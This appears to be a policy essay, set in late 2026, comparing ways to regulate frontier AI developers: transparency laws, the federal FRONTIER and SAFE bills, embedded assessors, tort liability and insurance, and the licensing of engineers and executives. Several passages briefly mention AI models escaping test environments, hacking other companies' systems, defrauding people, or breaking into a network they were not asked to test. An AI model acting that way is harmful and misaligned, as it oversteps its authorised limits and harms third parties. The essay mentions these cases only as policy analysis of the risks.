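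Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers the company as well as its products, including how the company protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

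Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to weaken it. The amendments brought its definitions close to California's and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers. Illinois legislators passed a third measure, Senate Bill 315, in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes its aim as making the largest AI models more transparent and accountable.

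These laws fit what CSIS calls an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before any of them became law, thought a compute trigger with duties on the whole company could be a sensible step towards a fully company-based trigger. The penalties are the weak part. A $1 million penalty is a thousandth of the research budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, and Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A company of that size will worry much more about customers, investors and courts learning that it broke a published promise than about the penalty.

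### FRONTIER and SAFE

The federal bills would give officials more power. They grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026. The draft would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would have licensed the private organisations that did the audits.

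In July the two representatives turned the core of that draft into the FRONTIER Act. Whether the Act covered a developer depended partly on its finances. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, one tier covered developers with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI over 36 months. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment.

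The July bill paired this emergency power with unusually clear protections for the developer. The company could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The maximum civil penalty was $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations were crimes.

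The bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out. That was a serious gap for a bill about what companies do in private, because outsiders often learn about a neglected safeguard or an abandoned procedure only when an employee tells them. Employees take a risk by speaking up. Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed the company had done so because they prioritised safety.

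The July version would also have barred states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. Trahan's revision of 19 November made the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, and it added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Without binding federal standards, an outside verifier could check a company's work, but the law would not set the level of safety required.

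Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. Their bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would test models inside the companies. Those models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also has rules on liability for harm to third parties.

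The newest idea in the SAFE draft is that CAISI could make a company set and keep to a limit on how fast its models gain abilities or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues read this as letting it in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on how fast AI ability grows has to apply to a company, because growth is measured from one model to the next. Limits on inputs, such as chips, would be much easier to enforce than limits on ability. For example, a developer with a million chips might use 600,000 for research and the rest to serve customers. A regulator could limit research to 300,000 chips, and an inspector could check the computers' records. The company could still earn money from the other 700,000. However, the limit would not stop its researchers, human or artificial, from finding ways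 to do more with each chip. A limit on the growth of ability would cover such discoveries, but it would need a reliable measure of ability, which nobody has yet.

| Law or bill | Who examines the company? | Can officials stop a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No compulsory outside audit | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
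| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Discussion draft |

SAFE is the more effective design on paper because it covers internal use and gives the evaluators a standard to apply. Its weakness is the 18-month delay before almost everything except the emergency power to halt a model would take effect. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, government evaluators might not start work until July 2028, about a year after the earliest dates people give for recursive self-improvement.

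California may act sooner. A report that Newsom commissioned, published in November 2026, proposed placing independent monitors in AI labs, allowing emergency shutdown orders and giving the state power to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on it with the legislature in January.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Companies have already accepted some outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. The accord that the White House announced with industry on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors comes from a new body, the Super Intelligence Force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. A deadline from the intelligence chief puts some pressure on companies, but missing it would not break a law passed by Congress.

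Two developers have given outside evaluators more access than an auditor would get on an occasional visit. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

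Placing assessors inside AI companies helps because they can compare a company's safety framework with what its engineers actually do. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their independence, since a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't choose or dismiss her. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also raises the question of how to ensure that access produces useful results. An assessor may be allowed into the building but lack the time, computers or permission to run important tests.

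In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They wanted mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. The agreements that followed have partly addressed the complaint about access, but the companies still decide who gets access and on what terms.

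### Who escapes, and who benefits?

A spending trigger misses small developers with strong models. A start-up that distils a leading model for $50 million is far below $1 billion, and its training run may also be below 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on the largest companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they think such rules would still be necessary because new kinds of danger are likely to appear first in the most advanced systems. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier, beyond heavy investment in protecting power grids and other infrastructure.

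Foreign developers are a bigger gap in company regulation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within months. An American law could bind DeepSeek's business in the United States, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the company's model weights. Rules on models have the same weakness, since no American inspector can visit a training run in China. This limits both approaches and gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

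Critics also worry that the rules would cover large companies that do little AI work. A trigger based on total revenue would catch a supermarket chain with a small research team. The $1 billion test counts only spending on general-purpose AI, which excludes both the supermarket and a bank that spends heavily on fraud detection. California's revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. Its flaw is that it excludes a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but has nothing to sell yet. Such a laboratory would have to give the state incident reports but not a safety framework, even though it might be doing the most advanced research of all.

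A developer could evade a spending trigger by splitting into subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all be under the limit, although together they spend $1.2 billion. The law has long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators look for common control, and labour law has a test for separate companies that operate as one. SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that there are so few of these companies that a split would be obvious. It would be harder to catch a deal between companies with different owners in which one pays for the research and the other keeps the model.

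A rule that covered every company would favour the largest ones, because a compliance programme costing $20 million takes 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 per cent of a $50 million one. A high spending threshold avoids this by exempting small companies. However, a company would face the whole compliance cost once it crossed the threshold, so one that spends $900 million might choose to sell itself to a larger rival rather than cross it alone.

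Incumbents can also gain by helping to write the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it. The criticism worked, but critics could make it only because somebody had leaked the draft. Companies lobby over every kind of AI rule, and a law written for five or ten of them gives each one a particularly strong reason to lobby.

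Supervisors may become too friendly with the companies they oversee. Auditors who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises the fact that companies still select the vendors who assess them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, a government team might be both faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This is a reason to prefer SAFE's design to FRONTIER's.

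Government supervisors can also fail, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. When it collapsed in March 2023, the bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had also grown very fast, and stricter supervision came late. AI companies grow even faster. Evaluators inside a laboratory will therefore achieve little unless they have deadlines to enforce and a superior willing to act on their findings.

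### What a company licence would add

None of the state laws requires a company to get permission before it starts work. A developer in California can train what it likes, as long as it publishes its framework, follows it and reports what goes wrong. A company licence would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Before training its next frontier model, the company would have to show that its security, staff checks and internal controls were good enough, and it could lose the licence if they deteriorated. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before the idea became politically unpopular.

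A licence for the company would cover internal use and automated research, which a licence to release a model would not. It would also spare officials from approving every update. Separate approval for each advanced model, as in the MONITOR Act, could become very slow if developers release improved versions every few weeks.

Revoking a company's licence may be too drastic to be a believable threat. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all rely on one developer's models, no official will want to close the developer down over a missed security deadline. A workable licence would need smaller sanctions, such as a ban on new training runs while existing services continue. Licensing would also give officials great power over a handful of companies before anyone has settled what counts as adequate testing or security. Much would depend on the judgement of whoever issued the first licences,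 so a refused company would need at least the fast hearing and court review that the July FRONTIER Act offered.

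## The case for liability after harm

Under a liability system, a developer needs no licence, and officials don't have to decide in advance how much testing or security is enough. The threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make the developer work that out.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Tort law lets people sue those who wrong them, for example by injuring them or damaging their property. The usual rule is negligence, under which the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test in a 1947 opinion about a runaway barge. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer could have spent $10 million on a filter that removed a 1 per cent chance of a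 $2 billion cyberattack. The expected harm was $20 million, so leaving out the filter was negligent.

Negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer because the victim has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe. A developer might do everything experts recommend, still release a model that causes great damage, and owe nothing under negligence law.

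Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. The neighbour is strictly liable for any injury because these activities are uncommon and create large risks however careful people are. Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Product liability can work similarly for defective goods. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a proposed statute that would make a developer pay for harm caused by a defective system even if the developer had taken "all possible care", unless someone had substantially modified the system.

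Strict liability also affects how much risky activity a company takes on. A developer that faces only negligence claims can ignore the risk that remains after it has taken reasonable care. If it also has to pay for harm resulting from that remaining risk, it may delay or cancel a release.

Under either rule, ordinary damages compensate the victim for the loss. Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish and deter, and American courts usually reserve them for reckless or malicious conduct.

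### What developers know

In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when a company knows more than a regulator about the risks of its business and how to reduce them. He argued that regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

AI developers know more about their models than regulators do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, says in a model bill for state legislatures that developers have practically exclusive access to the training data, test results and controls that determine whether an AI model is reasonably safe. An engineer may suspect that a safeguard fails in a way that no official test covers. The company can ignore that suspicion if the law requires only that the model pass the official tests, but it has a reason to investigate if it will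 have to pay for any harm the failure causes.

Supporters disagree about how much liability can accomplish. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until legislators set up proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on people outside the company. On this view, a company that expects to pay for those risks will treat them like any other cost, and legislators don't have to guess which precautions will matter in three years.

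The argument from knowledge is limited because a developer can't estimate the cost of a danger that it doesn't understand either. A negligence rule can also encourage developers to stay ignorant. An engineer's memo warning of a flaw is strong evidence for a future plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that engineers not write one. Strict liability reduces this problem because the company pays whether or not it knew of the flaw.

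### Harms too large to pay for

Shavell also described the main weakness of liability, which he called the "judgment-proof" problem. A person or company that could never pay the full damages has too little reason to avoid causing the harm. For example, a company worth $20 billion that runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in harm would lose at most $20 billion if the harm occurred.

Expected harm: 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

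Expected liability: 1/1,000 × $20 billion = $20 million

A precaution that cost $100 million and removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but the company would be spending $100 million to save $20 million. Strict liability doesn't help, because it makes the company more likely to owe damages without making it more able to pay them.

The largest developers are now much richer than this. Anthropic's valuation of $1.3 trillion is more than the entire harm in the example. But a valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. A start-up that distils a strong model for $50 million would have almost nothing to pay with.

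In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that would be impossible to compensate. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where they can still pay.

Suppose the model in the example also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident, such as shutting down a hospital's computers at a cost of $50 million. A court hearing the hospital's case would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the hospital accident has only a 1-in-10 chance of happening, so the court would have to set the damages at $10 billion. The developer could pay that. Since a lower risk would mean lower damages, it would now gain by spending $100 million on the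 precaution.

The method depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the hospital accident had only a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, five times what the company is worth. The company could pay the required damages only if the chance were at least about 1 in 20.

Smaller accidents do seem to happen. In November 2026 Rep. Sara Jacobs's office quoted her as saying that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Weil's proposal depends on such cases, because even an alarming near miss would give nobody a reason to sue if it caused no injury or damage.

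Liability could also give developers strong incentives to prevent small accidents ("warning shots") without doing very much about catastrophe, as Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. A filter that kept a model away from hospital networks, for example, would prevent accidents there but leave the larger risk in place. He would therefore make damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, with developers paying most when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

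A jury would find that hard to judge, and it would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The award might also be unconstitutional. It would be 200 times the compensation in the hospital case, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times would be constitutional. A legislature could impose a civil penalty instead, but then an agency would probably have to estimate the risk, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

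### Insurance and shared funds

Compulsory insurance increases the money available for damages. Weil would require developers to carry more cover as their models gained potentially dangerous abilities, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the $20 billion company had to buy another $80 billion of cover, its and its insurer's combined expected loss from the 1-in-1,000 risk would be $100 million. The $100 million precaution would then roughly break even, provided the insurer could verify it and cut the premium accordingly.

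That is still only a tenth of the expected harm, and insurance can't cover the rest. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion in capital worldwide in 2025. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and there are no records of AI catastrophes, so they could charge far too much or far too little.

A strict insurance requirement would also bring back the need for prior permission, because a developer that could not find an insurer would have to stop work. A few underwriters would then decide who could build frontier models, and a developer they turned down would have no right to a hearing.

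Nuclear power offers a model for sharing the cost of an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Each operator now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all roughly 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to help any remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme until 2065. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American power plant, cost the insurers only about $71 million.

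A similar fund for AI would have far fewer members. If five to ten frontier developers had to raise $16 billion, each would owe $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. The largest could afford it, and each developer would have a reason to report careless competitors, because it would have to help pay for their accidents. But $16 billion is less than 2 per cent of the $1 trillion harm in the example. It might not cover even a reactor accident, since Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

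The cap also protects operators from the cost of the worst accidents, and critics have long called it a subsidy. Regulators also license reactors and inspect them continuously, so the safety record of nuclear power is weak evidence of how liability would work by itself.

### Protection for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes reducing liability for developers that accept outside oversight. The government would license several competing private bodies. Developers could choose to join one, and those that did would have to meet its safety and security standards and pass a yearly audit. In exchange, nobody could sue them in tort when a customer misused their models.

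A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. For example, Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and started defrauding people on the internet.

Ball bases his case partly on a comparison with phone companies, which the victims of telephone fraud can't sue. He sees no better reason to make an AI developer pay for its customers' crimes. He also expects private bodies to update their standards faster than a government agency could. Having several such bodies would avoid a single powerful regulator that could be targeted by every group that wanted to slow AI down for its own reasons.

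Developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball responds that the government could revoke a careless certifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection. Officials might hesitate to do this if half the industry used the same certifier.

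A certified developer would also have less reason to exceed the standard, even if its own engineers knew the standard was too low. That would sacrifice much of the benefit that Shavell and Weil see in liability. A victim who could not sue the developer would often recover nothing, since the person who misused the model may be anonymous or have no money.

Ball accepts that legislators could weaken or remove the protection for very large harms, such as those above $500 million. The $20 billion company would then be liable for misuse that caused between $500 million and $20 billion in harm, and anything larger would bankrupt it. Requiring certifiers to put up their own money, and to lose it if they approved a careless developer, might do more to keep standards high.

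An Illinois bill would limit AI developers' liability for the largest harms. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that it covers "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), it could also meet the bill's requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules. This seems backwards, because developers could never pay for the largest harms and so already have too little reason to prevent them. The bill would weaken that reason further.

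Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers protection from liability if they published information about how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The House discussion draft of June 2026 protected auditors instead, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Auditors might refuse the work without this protection, since one disaster could ruin them, but it also means they risk little by approving a careless client. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes any blanket protection for severe harms because it regards liability as the backstop that gives developers' other obligations force.

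### Does the threat of lawsuits change behaviour?

Medicine has the longest record of trying to improve safety through lawsuits. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care in JAMA, and most of the studies found no link between the two. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence that greater liability was associated with fewer deaths, and the other five found only limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association with liability.

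This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that doctors would be just as careful if nobody could sue them. Researchers mostly compared places or periods with more and less legal pressure, such as before and after a state capped damages. They could not observe a health system with no liability.

There are also reasons to expect a weak effect in medicine. Insurers pay nearly all malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record. Few victims sue, and a large study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by doctors' negligence made a claim. A frontier developer might well respond more to liability than a doctor does, because it is a large company with its own lawyers and risk analysts, and because many more people would notice a disaster it caused. But the malpractice evidence suggests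 that compulsory insurance will do little for safety unless premiums reflect what each developer does.

Anaesthesia is a more encouraging case. American anaesthetists paid very high premiums in the 1980s, and their professional society responded by studying old claims to find out what had gone wrong and adopting standards for monitoring patients. Deaths and premiums both fell. The claims were useful partly because they gave anaesthetists information they had lacked, and AI developers lack similar information.

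### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability lawsuits to new rules as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects fights over who will pay. Experts in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) point out that existing law may not cover an AI agent that causes harm on its own initiative. If a customer asks an agent to test one network and it breaks into another, neither the customer nor the developer intended the crime, and the victim may struggle to prove that either was careless.

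Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the victim of the stray agent could sue the developer. Ball's plan would also leave developers liable for at least some of these accidents, so the two proposals are less opposed than they look. The harder disagreement is about customers who deliberately misuse a model. On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties argued that the makers of advanced models, as well as the users, should face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

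Several other proposals would make developers easier to sue. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The "Trump America AI Act", a discussion draft of March 2026, would give both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

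The strictest text is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for the states. It would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), it would also void contracts that make other businesses cover a developer's losses, and it would bar developers from forcing victims into private arbitration. These provisions do not solve the judgment-proof problem, so the bill would work much better if it also required insurance.

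The best-known American rulings so far concern chatbots and single victims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

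OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in the same month as the Florida ruling. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge rejected Walters's claim, partly because the journalist had not believed the story and OpenAI had warned users that its system made mistakes. Neither case establishes what a developer would owe after a cyberattack on thousands of businesses.

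The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised directive on product liability covers software, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a business could not use it to claim for a network wrecked by an AI agent. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after incidents with AI agents, in a debate that includes harm during testing. The revised directive probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped before its release, because it applies to products on the market.

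### Courts as regulators

Liability does well on several tests of legitimacy. A court acts after both sides have presented evidence and the plaintiff has proved harm, and the loser can appeal. No official can keep a disfavoured company out of business by refusing it a licence. Plaintiffs can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal what its managers knew about a danger, but a settlement can keep those documents from the public.

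Liability after harm gives developers less notice of what the law requires than rules set in advance. Under negligence law, a company may learn what counted as reasonable care only when a jury decides that it fell short. Tort law also differs from state to state, so the same safeguard on the same model may satisfy a jury in Texas but not one in California. A national statute could reduce these differences, but juries would still have to apply words such as "reasonable" to a technology that changes every few months.

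The delay is harder to fix. The Garcia case took almost two years to go from a death to a settlement, and it involved one family and two companies with plenty of money. A court could order compensation for the survivors of an engineered epidemic only after the harm was done. Tort law also rarely makes the individual who caused the harm pay, because employers normally pay for their staff's negligence. An engineer who disabled a safeguard to meet a deadline might lose a job but would probably pay none of the damages.

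## The case for licensing and vetting individual developers

Some proposals would make individual engineers personally answerable. Under a licensing scheme, engineers must show they are competent, and they lose the right to practise if they behave badly. Personnel vetting checks whether they can be trusted with a particular secret, however skilled they are. Limits on work and travel apply to people who already have valuable knowledge and might take it to a rival country. These measures address different risks, although people often discuss them as one idea. For example, a brilliant engineer with large gambling debts might pass the licence exam and fail the vetting, and a loyal but careless one might do the reverse.

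### A licence to practise

Sharma (2025), a law professor, would require AI engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. Engineers would help write technical standards for each field that uses AI, and would police their own profession as doctors do. She aims to shift control over design from companies to engineers. For AI systems that directly affect public safety, the National Society of Professional Engineers similarly wants the people who build or oversee them to meet the standards of a professional engineering licence.

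The best argument for a licence is that it gives an engineer the power to refuse. If a manager wants to release a model before the safety tests are finished, he can replace an unlicensed engineer who objects, but a licensed engineer can answer that she would lose the right to work if she signed, and any licensed replacement would have to say the same. An article in the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, notes that the legal profession encourages even its most junior members to question their superiors, and calls for something similar among AI developers. This only works if the professional body punishes engineers who sign off on such releases. Whistleblower laws such as California's provide some of the same protection without requiring an exam.

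Schneier (2024) notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. Texas became the first state to license them in 1998, and its licensing board asked the two main computing societies to help design an exam. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 it withdrew from the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing. The ACM's council feared that the public would read a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, and believed that nobody yet knew enough to make that promise.

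Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, gave more practical reasons against licensing. They had chaired an ACM task force on software in dangerous settings such as aircraft and medical implants. Candidates would first have had to pass a general engineering exam that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Examiners usually took three years to update a test, and they used only multiple-choice questions because failed candidates had challenged subjective marking. Nearly every state also exempted engineers who worked for a company, so a licensing law would have missed almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software.

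In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, Parnas (2002) argued that the usual reasons for licensing engineers also applied to programmers, because software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft.

The United States did not have a dedicated licensing exam for software engineering until 2013. Only 81 people took it in five annual sittings, according to NCEES, the council that runs the country's engineering exams. NCEES dropped the exam after April 2019. The April 2017 sitting had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). IEEE-USA, which had helped to develop the exam, said that many good software engineers were not prepared for the general exam that came first. An NCEES official's explanation was that few people will sit an exam if state boards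 don't regulate the work.

The exam's failure mostly shows that engineers won't seek a licence they don't need, so it is weak evidence about a compulsory one. A law on frontier AI could also remove the exemption for company employees. The objection about knowledge is much harder to answer. An exam written in late 2023 would have predated the first reasoning models, and if examiners revised it at the old pace, they would only now be replacing it. Doctors' licences, which rest on a much older body of knowledge, are a better test of whether compulsory licensing protects the public.

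It is also unclear who would need a licence. Knight and Leveson asked whether the requirement would cover testers, project managers and even people who use a spreadsheet or design a website. In construction, only the engineer who authorises the plans needs a licence, however many people worked on them. An AI law could similarly require a licensed person to approve each large training run or release. That would be far more workable than licensing thousands of employees.

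A licence would also expose engineers to malpractice lawsuits. Knight and Leveson explained that American courts had rejected claims of computer malpractice because programmers did not belong to a licensed profession. Malpractice suits would make engineers pay personally for bad work, which ordinary tort law rarely does. However, engineers would probably need insurance, which cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions at the time. They might then follow whatever practice their insurers preferred, even if they thought another was safer.

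### Duties on executives

The person who approves a training run will usually be senior, so a licence for that person would come close to a legal duty on executives. The United States already has such a duty in accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives must personally certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name the person responsible for each important part of their business, and a regulator must approve that person before they start. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament wanted this power because committees had made so many decisions that regulators struggled to punish senior bankers after the financial crisis.

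The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020. About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence that the regime works, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and better reported behaviour doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. Ministers also came to think the regime was too costly, and in 2025 they proposed halving its administrative burden.

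Regulators have fined few individuals under the regime. The case closest to AI involved Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018, TSB's move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and the next year they fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the bank's main supplier. A fine of that size would hardly trouble a senior executive at a frontier developer, but a ban from the industry might.

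Recent events at OpenAI suggest that executives are a better target for licensing and vetting than engineers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company who described years of internal warnings about security. Anyone who could read OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff took their concerns to top managers and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, in a separate place under strict controls. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work.

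If this account is right, the engineers knew what was wrong and said so. An exam would have changed nothing, but an executive personally responsible for security would have had a strong reason to listen to them. A law could require each frontier developer to name one executive responsible for protecting model weights and another responsible for the internal use of models. The main danger is that executives would protect themselves with paperwork, since a regulator can check a file of signed approvals more easily than the quality of a decision.

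### Vetting for access

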